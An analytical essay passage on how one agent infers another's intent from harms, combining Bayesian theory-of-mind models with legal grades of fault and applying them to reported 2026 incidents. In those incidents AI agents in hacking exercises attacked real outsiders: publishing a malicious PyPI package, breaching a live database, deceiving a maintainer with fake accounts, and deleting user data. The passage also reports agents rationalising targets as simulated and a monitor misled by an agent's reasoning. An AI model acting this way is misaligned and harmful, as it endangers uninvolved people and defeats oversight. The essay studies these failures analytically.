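The binary verdict also depends on B's own movements, even though A does the same thing in every round. Each round that B spends on A's link multiplies the odds of hostility by 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), and each round that it spends elsewhere divides them by 19. If B had spent five rounds on each link, it would have thought hostility and care equally likely. If it had spent four on A's link and six elsewhere, it would have been 99.7% sure that A cared about it and had slipped four times.

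B can't tell from the six outages whether A is hostile or indifferent, because both kinds of agent would have caused them equally often. All the evidence on that question comes from the four rounds in which nothing happened to B. An observer that updates its opinion of A only when it suffers a loss would ignore this evidence.

B could at least learn that it needed another hypothesis, though not which one, by checking how well its favourite hypothesis predicted the record, as well as whether it did better than the alternative. The chance that a hostile A would depart from its plan four or more times in ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

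A more flexible idea of hostility would not help B predict what happens when it changes links. If B could adjust how often it expects a hostile A to pursue it, the rate that best fits the ten rounds would be 60%. B would then expect A to follow it in 60% of its link changes, although A has no interest in following it. If B instead defined "hostile" to include anyone who floods the link while B is using it, the label would be correct, but B could no longer use it to predict whether changing links would help.

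### Tests that B can run

B can change something and see how A reacts instead of waiting for useful evidence to turn up. The table shows what B should expect from each kind of A. Quillien (2023) argues that it is highly adaptive for people to care how much someone values them, because this can help them decide whom to trust or avoid. B has the same practical reason to find out how much A values it.

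| Why the outage happened | B moves to the second link | A harmless job becomes slightly better for A than the fast one | A learns that B is on its link | Checking the link becomes cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, as an end | A follows if it costs little | A keeps to the fast job | A carries on | A checks in order to find B |
| Purpose, as a means | A follows if it costs little | A switches | A carries on | A checks in order to find B |
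| Knowledge | A stays | A switches | A carries on, since it knew already | No change |
| Recklessness | A stays | A switches | A stops if its λ is above 0.1 | A checks if its λ is above 0.1 |
| Negligence | A stays | A switches | A stops if its λ is above 0.1 | No change, unless something brings the check to A's attention |
| Pure accident (a slip) | A stays | A switches | No change, since A already meant to spare B | No change |

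The best test for purpose is for B to move to the second link, since only an A that wants the outage will follow, as Bratman's terror bomber would. Offering A a harmless alternative identifies only an A that enjoys B's outages.

B can also measure spite by how much A will give up to follow B to another link. Suppose A would lose 1 by running the fast job on the second link instead of its usual one. If A has no other use for the outage, it values the outage at −30λ, so it follows only if λ is below about −0.03. In the ten rounds, A stayed on its usual link four times, which suggests a λ above −0.03, and knowingly flooded B's link six times, which suggests a λ below 0.1. B can therefore place λ in a narrow band around zero without deciding in advance which type of agent A is.

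None of the tests separates a knowing A from a reckless A whose λ is below 0.1. Both carry on after they learn that B is there, and neither has any reason to check. B can treat them as the same and still predict what A does next almost as well.

### Low concern or a false belief

A's choice depends only on the product of λ and p, so B can't work out both numbers from it. In statistical terms, the choices don't *identify* λ and p. If A has a λ of 1 and sees a 5% chance of causing an outage, the product is 0.05. It is also 0.05 if A has a λ of 0.05 and is certain it will cause one. A runs the fast job in both cases, and B can't tell them apart from A's choices alone, however many rounds it watches, as long as A's estimates stay the same.

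Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, gives the example of someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it. This could be cruel if they knew what was in the bag, but it is an honest mistake if they thought it was empty.

The simplest solution is to tell A that B is on the link. Then p is 1 for both agents, and the product is λ. The A with a λ of 1 stops, and the A with a λ of 0.05 carries on. Even young children seem to understand part of this. Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues found in *Beliefs about desires* that four- and five-year-olds expect people who know their options to make more stable choices than people who don't.

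Until A has this information, B has to average over what A might have believed:

P(λ | outage) = the sum of P(λ and belief | outage) over every belief A might have had

Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be indifferent (λ = 0) or to care about B as much as itself (λ = 1). An indifferent A runs the fast job whether or not it has noticed B, but a caring A runs it only if it hasn't noticed B. If there was an 80% chance that A had noticed B, an outage raises the probability that A is indifferent from 50% to 83%. If there was only a 10% chance, the probability rises to 53%.

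*When giving more makes you look worse* (Horner, Btesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people average over hidden circumstances in this way. The 129 participants judged how much someone cared about them after that person shared part of a pot of money. The pot held either $20 or $100, and participants couldn't always see which. When they couldn't, they thought a person who gave $25 cared *less* than one who gave $20. Only someone with $100 could give $25, so the larger gift revealed that the giver had kept $75 of the $100.

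People's average judgments correlated 0.96 with the predictions of a Bayesian model, but people gave too little weight to the odds. The chance that the giver had $100 was 20% in one condition and 80% in the other, but people judged as if the chances were about 41% and 61%. An observer with the same weakness would give too little weight to its own information about whether A was likely to have noticed it.

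The same reversal can happen with harms. Suppose A sends B a warning just before A floods the link, and the warning saves B 2 of the 30 it would have lost. The harm is slightly smaller, but A can look worse, because B now knows that A knew B was there. Without the warning, B would have allowed for the possibility that A hadn't noticed.

Telling A about B is a good test only if A receives the message and believes it. B also has to say how much it loses from an outage, because an A that thinks B loses only 1 will run the fast job with any λ below 3. If B adds a threat, it will learn less about λ, because an A that is indifferent to B's loss may stop to avoid retaliation.

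An actor may also be unsure what other people want. *Reasoning about social preferences with uncertain beliefs* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2021) includes this uncertainty in a model of how people judge each other's social preferences, and two experiments supported the model. On the link, A might know that B is there but think B is running a backup and won't mind an interruption.

### Why negligence needs a model of attention

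If A stops once it knows about B, B learns that A would have spared B had it known earlier, but not why A didn't know. A negligent A and an A that had no way of finding out will both stop. They differ in what they could have noticed and in how they decide where to look, and B can't learn either of these from seeing A stop.

Quillien and colleagues give the example of a host who serves you a dish containing something you are allergic to. The host may not care about you, may have forgotten about the allergy, or may never have known. Their experiment avoided the problem of telling these explanations apart by making every choice deliberate, and they leave that problem for future research.

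One approach is to treat checking as another choice with a cost. When A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is on the link, and its λ is between 0.1 and one third, a check that lets it spare B raises its weighted total by

9λ − 0.9

If the check would lower A's utility by 0.5 and A runs the fast job without checking, B can infer that A's λ is below about 0.16, provided A considered the check and decided against it. That would make A reckless. A negligent A never considered the check, so B can't infer λ from its decision.

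B therefore needs some estimate of how likely a warning is to catch A's attention. Suppose caring agents overlook one warning in ten and indifferent agents overlook five in ten. If B starts out undecided, it will be 83% sure that A is indifferent after one oversight. If both kinds of agent overlook warnings equally often, B learns nothing from the oversight. B would have to learn these rates from A's past behaviour or from similar agents, which would take a lot of evidence.

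In people, attention and concern are probably somewhat linked. Quillien and colleagues suggest that someone who makes incoherent choices about your welfare may value you little, because they aren't thinking about how their decisions affect you. The link may be much weaker in software. If A's designers didn't connect A to the status light, A can't notice the light however much it cares about B.

B can sometimes time its messages to tell whether A is forgetful or indifferent. If A cares about B but forgets about it, A won't flood the link when a reminder arrives just before the job, but may flood it again on days without one. An indifferent A will flood the link with or without a reminder.

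### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of building B's opponent model.

| Design | What B estimates | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Whether A is hostile or slipped | Filters out noise when other agents either cooperate or fight | Mistakes indifference for hostility or for repeated slips |
| Binary plus indifference | Whether A is hostile, indifferent or caring, allowing for slips | Predicts whether A will pursue B | Mistakes a caring agent with a false belief for an indifferent one |
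| Continuous λ with beliefs | How much A cares, and what A thought would happen | Predicts how A will respond to new options and new information | Needs to know A's options and payoffs, and takes a lot of computation |
| The four legal grades | A's state of mind about one harm | Describes how culpable that harm was | Predicts A's next choice poorly |

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes a model observer much like the one that adds indifference. Twenty adults watched 24 short animations of a large agent and a small one moving around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. They judged whether the large agent wanted to help the small one, hinder it, or reach the flower or the tree. In the model, a helper gains when the small agent does well, and a hinderer gains when it does badly. An agent that only wants to reach the flower or the tree is in effect indifferent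 to the small one. The model infers the goals that best explain the agents' movements.

By the end of the animations, the model's probabilities correlated 0.97 with people's judgments. In one animation, the large agent passed over both the flower and the tree, so it might have wanted either. Then it stepped down and blocked the small agent's path, which was strong evidence of hindering according to both people's judgments and the model's probabilities. If A followed B to the second link, that would reveal A's intent in much the same way.

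Ullman and colleagues assumed that the agents knew their surroundings, and they told participants so. If a large agent blocked a corridor because it hadn't seen the small one, the model's only available explanations would have been a wish to hinder, a wish for the flower or the tree, or a random misstep.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) includes indifference among its hypotheses, but not spite. Its agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, values another player's payoff in proportion to its confidence that the other player is also a reciprocator. The agent allows for selfish players (λ = 0), players who are always altruistic (λ = 1), and mistakes by any player. In one example, Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3. If she keeps her money, Bob infers that she is probably selfish. But if Bob has just refused to help her, he also considers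 that she may be a reciprocator responding to his refusal.

The researchers let the Bayesian Reciprocator compete with simpler strategies in simulated evolution. Cooperation among the simpler strategies broke down once slips affected more than a tenth of moves, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at two to three times that rate. It can forgive a bad move by a player it already trusts because it treats slips as one more thing to estimate.

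An observer with the same list would handle the ten rounds well, since A is selfish in this sense. But if A had pursued B from link to link, the observer would have had to call it selfish and unusually clumsy. Leaving out spite is therefore as risky as leaving out indifference if B might meet an agent that wants to harm it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that their framework could include players who give up some of their own payoff to make others worse off, by giving the other player's payoff a negative sign.

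Neither model allows for an agent that doesn't know what its action will do. B could model such an agent with an *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning by an agent that can't see everything around it. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the world, updates these as it observes more, and picks the plan with the best expected result. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend this so that the agent can also be unsure about other agents' minds. In their fuller models, another agent's beliefs, its rewards and what it can observe are separate components.

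B needs to separate what A can see from what A minds. Its hypotheses could include an A that sees the status light and doesn't mind the outage, an A that would mind but can't see the light, and an A that sees the light only some of the time. An ordinary POMDP would treat A's effect on the link as background noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent that treats another agent as noise can't update its view of that agent, however often they meet.

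Most models of how people infer goals allow for mistaken actions but not for bad planning. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that also allows for mistaken goals and plans, partly because people need to recognise mistakes when deciding whether to blame or forgive. In two kinds of puzzle, the model explained people's inferences better than the alternatives did.

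Recent work has mostly refined models of how an observer estimates someone's concern for others. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) gives another Bayesian model of how an observer learns people's social preferences from ambiguous choices, and Horner and colleagues include hidden resources in their model. Neither these two models nor the Bayesian Reciprocator is used to test whether an observer can tell purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence apart. Horner and colleagues write that we know little about how people judge someone's concern for them when it isn't clear whether that person acted intentionally.

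The legal grades would make a poor opponent model because they describe individual acts, while B has to predict how an agent will behave. The same A can be reckless one day and negligent the next. When a reckless agent learns that B is there, it will stop if its λ is 0.2 but carry on if its λ is 0.05, just as a knowing agent with that λ would.

If B needs a grade, perhaps for a complaint to A's owner, it can work one out from A's reasons, A's beliefs and a standard for what A should have known, but it can't infer λ from the grade.

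### The case for staying with two

A single outage gives B no evidence to separate a hostile A from an indifferent one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays where it started. If B would respond to both in the same way, it gains nothing by listing them separately. In the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, Au and Nau did very well with a program that only classified surprising moves as deliberate or accidental. Mahadew and Shock found that finer hypotheses hardly changed how much their agent forgave.

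That game has only two moves, though, and neither lets a player get out of the way, so the other player never has to decide whether to follow. Hostile and indifferent players both defect, so an observer can rarely tell them apart. On the two links, they behave differently whenever B moves.

Richer models also take much more computation. A may be modelling B while B models A, and each extra level multiplies the work. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that with at most M models at each of *l* levels, an agent must solve on the order of Mˡ planning problems. Ten models at each of three levels would mean about a thousand problems, each of which can be very hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz 2014) uses random sampling to make the beliefs easier to track, but this doesn't reduce the number of possible plans.

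B could also predict A's moves without modelling A's mind. Kleiman-Weiner (2025) describes an AI system that represents people as following simple scripts, such as "cross the crosswalk", which it writes as computer code. He reports that the system predicts human behaviour quickly and accurately. The script "run the fast job on the usual link" predicts all ten of A's moves without reference to λ. This script is probably B's best model as long as nothing changes, but B can't use it to predict what A will do after a message, or when a harmless job becomes available.

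Overfitting is another reason for caution, because a flexible model can fit past behaviour closely and then fail in new situations. Ullman and colleagues compared their observer with a model that predicted people's judgments from ten visual cues, such as the distance between the large agent and the small one. Over all the animations, the cue-based model did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.77 against the observer's 0.83. But when they fitted the cue-based model only to animations in which no boulder moved and tested it on the rest, its correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets, it fell to 0.36.

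The observer that overfitted here had no theory of what agents want, and it had a separate weight to fit for every cue. Adding indifference to B's list gives B one more hypothesis but no new weights to fit, so B is much less likely to overfit.

Considering indifference as a further hypothesis also makes B only slightly less sure of A's hostility when A is in fact hostile. Suppose B moves to the second link and A follows. With equal priors, B is then 95% sure that A is hostile if it considers only two hypotheses, and 90% sure if it also considers indifference. If A follows a second time, the figures rise to 99.7% and 99.4%.

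Beliefs are harder to add, because B has to estimate how likely A was to know about the side effect, and after one or two outages B may have no evidence for that estimate. B would then usually do better to keep a short list of hypotheses and send A a message than to build a detailed model of what A might have believed.

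## What tests on AI agents that harmed outsiders show

Researchers can return an AI model to an earlier moment and see how it responds to a different message. In 2026, several AI agents attacked people and companies that had nothing to do with the exercises the agents were working on. Researchers then replayed the agents' records from just before the attacks, changed the information the agents saw, and counted how often the agents still attacked.

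### From operational failure to recklessness

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a version of its model Claude was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, breaking into a practice network to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently attacked real targets believing the targets were simulated. If so, the harms were close to pure accidents on the models' part, and the fault lay mainly with whoever had set up the network.

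By September 9, Anthropic had changed its view and attributed the attacks to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also accepted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had written. In August, it had found a fourth incident in records that its first search had missed.

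Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it used other AI models to classify most of the results. It trusts comparisons between two versions of a test more than any single percentage. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to Anthropic's records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### Deliberate attacks on targets that might not be real

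The models attacked their targets deliberately, but they were mistaken about whether the targets were real or whether they were off limits. The *Model Penal Code* grades attitudes to facts like these separately. If a man deliberately shoots at what he takes for a shop dummy and kills a person, he hasn't killed purposely, but he may have been reckless or negligent about whether the figure was a person.

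The most serious of Anthropic's incidents involved harm both as a side effect and as a means. The model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, expecting its practice target to install it. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that routinely examine new packages. These installations were a side effect, because the plan needed only the practice target to install the package. But one of the machines leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database. That intrusion was a means, because Mythos 5 was still working on the exercise and chose to look in the database.

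### Mythos 5 and the package

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it came from real systems. But during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding technical details that suggested the network was real. In 88% of replays, the model wrote that the target might be real, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly the same rate as without the added details.

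Anthropic had much more success when it added a line plainly telling Mythos 5 that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. The model then never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. These replays are close to Reinhard Frank's test, which asks whether someone would still have acted if they had been certain of the harm. Mythos 5 apparently would not have, at least by that route, so it seems to have gambled on the target being fake.

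Recklessness fits best, provided that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk it was taking. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, suggests that it was. The model wrote that the site's defences against bots seemed like the real internet, and that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic also interrupted copies of the run to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. When asked shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged in almost nine out of ten cases that they might.

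Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5% when Anthropic asked for a probability, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% risk is hard to justify when the agent stands to gain only the flag in an exercise, and it could have tested whether the network was real before uploading anything. Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the model to behave, says that a model that thinks it is being tested would be prudent to "behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

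Mythos 5 could be called negligent, because by the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never acknowledged any risk when asked. But it had found no good evidence that the risk had gone. An agent that notices a danger, commits to a plan and then convinces itself that the danger has gone shouldn't be given a lower grade of fault as a result.

Mythos 5 could also be said to have acted with knowledge, if it never believed its own statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model had described its surroundings as simulated. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence, so it isn't enough to show that the model knew its surroundings were real.

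### The model that checked

An unreleased Anthropic research model investigated more thoroughly. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the open internet while looking for it. It wrote roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning about whether this internet was real, and ran tests. It found genuine security certificates, but also replies that seemed to arrive too fast, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one. When it eventually recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

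Negligence seems the right grade for the break-in. Once the model had settled on its theory, it nearly always answered that its targets weren't real, so it was probably no longer aware of a risk. But it should have been, because a fresh copy of the model read 66% of the same evidence as pointing to the real internet, while the model itself had read only 31% that way.

That comparison is a useful way to set a standard for negligence. A fresh copy has the same abilities and the same evidence, without an unfinished exercise to bias it. (A share of the evidence isn't a probability, so 66% isn't the chance that a competent agent would have given to the internet being real. And if the copy were biased in the same way, the standard would be too low.)

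The model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of care than it looks. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and always did when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real. When its instructions let it quit without penalty if the exercise was broken, it always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

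The fourth incident was probably negligence too, although Anthropic has examined it only briefly. An early version of another model, Opus 4.6, accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read someone's personal information. It never questioned whether it had permission, and only about 1% of its reasoning passages mentioned that a machine might be unrelated to the exercise.

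### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company. Its exercise was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat app, but it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. It took the records as a means to its goal, since it was searching them for the name it needed.

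When Anthropic asked, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. Anthropic then replayed the attack with different additions to the record.

| What Anthropic added | Replays with any action against the company | Replays in which the model scanned the system, changed data or tried to get round a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
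| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system refusing access | 23% | 2% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made little difference, presumably because the model already believed the company was real. The notice and the ban made a large difference, so the attack seems to have depended on the model's assumption that it had permission.

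Opus 4.7 therefore knew the company was real when it acted, but was probably negligent about whether it had permission. It questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of replays. Yet when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, and whether this covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. The best argument for recklessness is that, when asked, it put the probability that the company was unrelated to the exercise at 25% on average. If it had that doubt in mind during the attack, it was reckless. But it may have considered the possibility only because Anthropic asked.

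The fall to 0% doesn't show that Opus 4.7 cared about the company, because a model that was indifferent to outsiders but obeyed its operator would also have stopped. Similarly, A may leave B's link alone because it fears retaliation.

### Two meanings of "reckless"

Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's attack reckless because the model believed the system was real. Anthropic defines recklessness in one place as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task", and in another as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Unlike the *Model Penal Code*'s definition, neither requires the model to be aware of the risk, or the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable.

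Anthropic's use of "reckless" covers most of the legal scale. It includes a model that knowingly harms an outsider to finish its task and one that never thinks about outsiders. Even purposeful harm can qualify if the model uses it as a means. The term mainly excludes harm for its own sake. So a developer's report that a model was reckless doesn't necessarily mean the developer found that the model knew of the danger.

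Anthropic's sense of recklessness is more helpful than the legal grade for predicting a model's behavior, because it describes a lasting tendency. The two faults Anthropic describes also correspond roughly to the two quantities B has to estimate. Recklessness in this sense is much like giving outsiders' welfare a low weight, λ, compared with the task, and biased reasoning distorts p, the model's estimate of the chance of harm.

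### The maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a worse case in July while testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, which it had deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution, so the model may have had no legitimate way to succeed.

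In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project that it thought supplied software to a machine in the practice network. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

Deceiving the maintainer was a means, because the plan could hardly work unless the maintainer accepted the code. The fake accounts are good evidence of this. Like Bratman's terror bomber, Mythos 5 kept track of whether its plan was working and took further steps to make it succeed. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people who installed the software could also have been harmed. That harm would have been a side effect, since Mythos 5's target was a machine in the practice network.

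So Mythos 5 deliberately deceived whoever was behind the account. But it referred to the people involved as "personas", as if the testers had invented them. Its grade for deceiving a real person depends on whether it believed they were invented. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers weren't yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

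*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its full record with a summary so that it doesn't run out of space. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 edits, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Some edits were circumstantial, such as a note that an account had existed long before the exercise. Others were explicit. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people, and another that the maintainer was not an authorised target. The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulated setting, or asked it about the maintainer.

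After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With an added section containing an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in its answers. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. It sometimes argued that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. All 15 kinds of argument favoured the maintainer being simulated, whereas ordinary confusion would presumably produce some errors in the other direction.

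The original attack is best described as reckless about whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 had good reason to suspect that the maintainer was, and its arguments to the contrary look more like excuses for a risk it had noticed than a failure to notice one. The replays can't show that it knew this during the original attack, because it had less information then. They do suggest that knowing more might not have stopped it. Duff would count that as evidence of indifference, while Alexander would blame the model only for risks it was aware of.

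### Why the two studies of Mythos 5 disagree

In Anthropic's study, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when it learned for certain that the target was real, which suggests recklessness. In AISI's study, it carried on after 16 edits that should have left it in little doubt. If its answers reflected what it believed while it was acting, those replays suggest that it acted knowingly.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers put the information in different places. Anthropic put its decisive line in the latest output the model had read. AISI put its edits in a long summary that also contained the model's own list of next steps, which still included submitting malicious code. Another Anthropic experiment shows how much placement can matter. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder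 and the test.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic's replay also began earlier, before Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. AISI's replays began after the model had created an account and contacted the maintainer. AISI also counted preparations for an attack as continuing, and it allowed the model up to 50 turns, which gave it more chances to go wrong.

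So the two studies may well describe the same agent, one that usually stops when it sees a clear warning and otherwise continues with its plan. It would be misleading to conclude that it cared about outsiders in one study and not in the other.

In one of its 16 edits, AISI also told Mythos 5 that compromising the project would not get it to the flag. The model carried on anyway, so it wasn't simply trading the maintainer's interests for success in the exercise. An agent making that trade would have dropped a harmful plan that it expected to fail.

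### Acting against a stated belief

Järviniemi and colleagues ran the same experiment on seven models, including Mythos 5. Six of them often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

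The figures from the package incident show how little Mythos 5's statements predicted its behaviour. Let *a* be the rate at which it acts outside the exercise after writing that the target might be real, and *b* the rate when it hasn't written this. If these rates are the same with and without the added evidence, then

0.11*a* + 0.89*b* = 0.45

0.88*a* + 0.12*b* = 0.45

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 0.45. Knowing whether the model had written that the target might be real wouldn't have helped anyone predict what it did next.

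A gap like this may arise because the question draws the model's attention to something it wasn't considering while it worked, so it doesn't prove that the model knows about the harm and doesn't mind. A model that has the information but never thinks about it is more like the father who forgot the bath than the farmer who burned down his house. In AISI's replays of the incident, models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

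Another Anthropic experiment helps distinguish these explanations. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions in the package incident might do real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases, and in 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. If it had forgotten about the danger, the question should have stopped it, so this result favours recklessness over negligence. It also suggests that the model was adjusting its stated belief to fit its plan.

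Legal grades of fault assume that a person's awareness of a risk can influence what they do. We blame a reckless driver more than a negligent one because the reckless driver was aware of a reason to slow down and disregarded it. If an agent's statements about risk are unconnected to whatever determines its next action, they can't show that it disregarded a known risk. In that case, its behaviour after a clear and recent warning is better evidence than its answers to questions. Whether a model has beliefs in the full sense is a separate problem.

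This also makes B's task harder, because B can't just ask A how likely it thought an outage was and use the answer as p. A's stated estimate may not be the one it acts on, and A may lower its estimate whenever a higher one would get in the way of the job. An agent that lowers its estimates in this way will behave as if its λ were low, even if it sincerely reports that it would never knowingly harm anyone.

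An automatic monitor that Anthropic tested had the same difficulty. When it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the package incident, because the talk of a simulation led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

### A hundred simulated exercises

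Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such attacks are. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to reach the flag, and the researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at the reasons models gave for not completing an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not completing an attack |
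|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's reasons for not attacking matter as much as its attack rate. GPT-5.5 (an OpenAI model, like the other two GPTs) never tried to deliver malicious code, but mainly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. It might attack more often if attacking were easier. Someone who counted only completed attacks would think it was as careful as Opus 5.5.

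The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether the exercise was a test of its alignment, meaning whether it would act as its developers intended. The newer models considered this much more often, so they may have behaved well partly because they suspected what the researchers were looking for.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. If it really believed this, it was not even reckless about harming a real person, although it still broke the rules of the exercise. But the same statement from a model connected to the real internet would be false, as Mythos 5's talk of personas was.

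## How the response should depend on the grade

B can respond to an outage without settling exactly what A was thinking. It can tell A about the harm, pay A to stop, penalise A, or protect itself by blocking A's traffic or moving to another link. The grade matters when it changes which of these responses will work or how much B has to spend.

### Four responses to an outage

An indifferent A (λ = 0) gains 3 by running the fast job instead of the slow one, so it will switch for any payment above 3. A penalty works differently, because A pays it only if there is an outage. If A can see B on the link, any penalty above 3 is enough. If A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is there, a penalty of F per outage works only if

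0.3 × F > 3

so F must be above 10. The reckless A needs a penalty more than three times as large as the knowing A, although the law treats it as less culpable.

A message can therefore make a small penalty effective. Suppose the penalty is 5. An indifferent A that puts the risk at 0.3 expects to lose 1.5 and carries on. Once B says it is on the link, A expects to lose 5 and stops. Neither the message nor the penalty alone would have stopped this A.

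Suppose A gains a further 5 from the outage, perhaps because B's customers come to A while B is offline. A payment or penalty then has to be above 8. A message telling A that an outage costs B 30 may even make things worse, because A also learns that B would pay up to 30 to avoid one.

If A never noticed the risk, it needs information about the risk, and that is enough to stop it if its λ is above 0.1. Threatening a penalty has no effect until A has that information, because A doesn't expect to cause an outage.

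| Why the outage happened | Tell A | Pay A | Penalise A | Move to another link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (A gains 5 from the outage) | May lead A to ask for more | More than 8, and A may ask again | More than 8 | A follows if it costs little |
| Knowledge | Little use | More than 3 | More than 3 | Works |
| Recklessness (A puts the risk at 0.3) | Works if λ is above 0.1 | More than 3 | More than 10 | Works |
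| Negligence | Works if λ is above 0.1 | Unnecessary if telling A works | No effect until A notices the risk | Works |
| Pure accident (a slip) | Helps A find the fault | No effect | Gives A a reason to fix its launcher | Works |

(The payments and penalties are for an A with a λ of 0.)

Moving works for every grade except purpose, so if B can move easily, it may as well do so without working out why A caused the outage. B has more reason to find out if moving is hard, because a message, which takes almost no effort, might be enough.

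### Does paying invite more harm?

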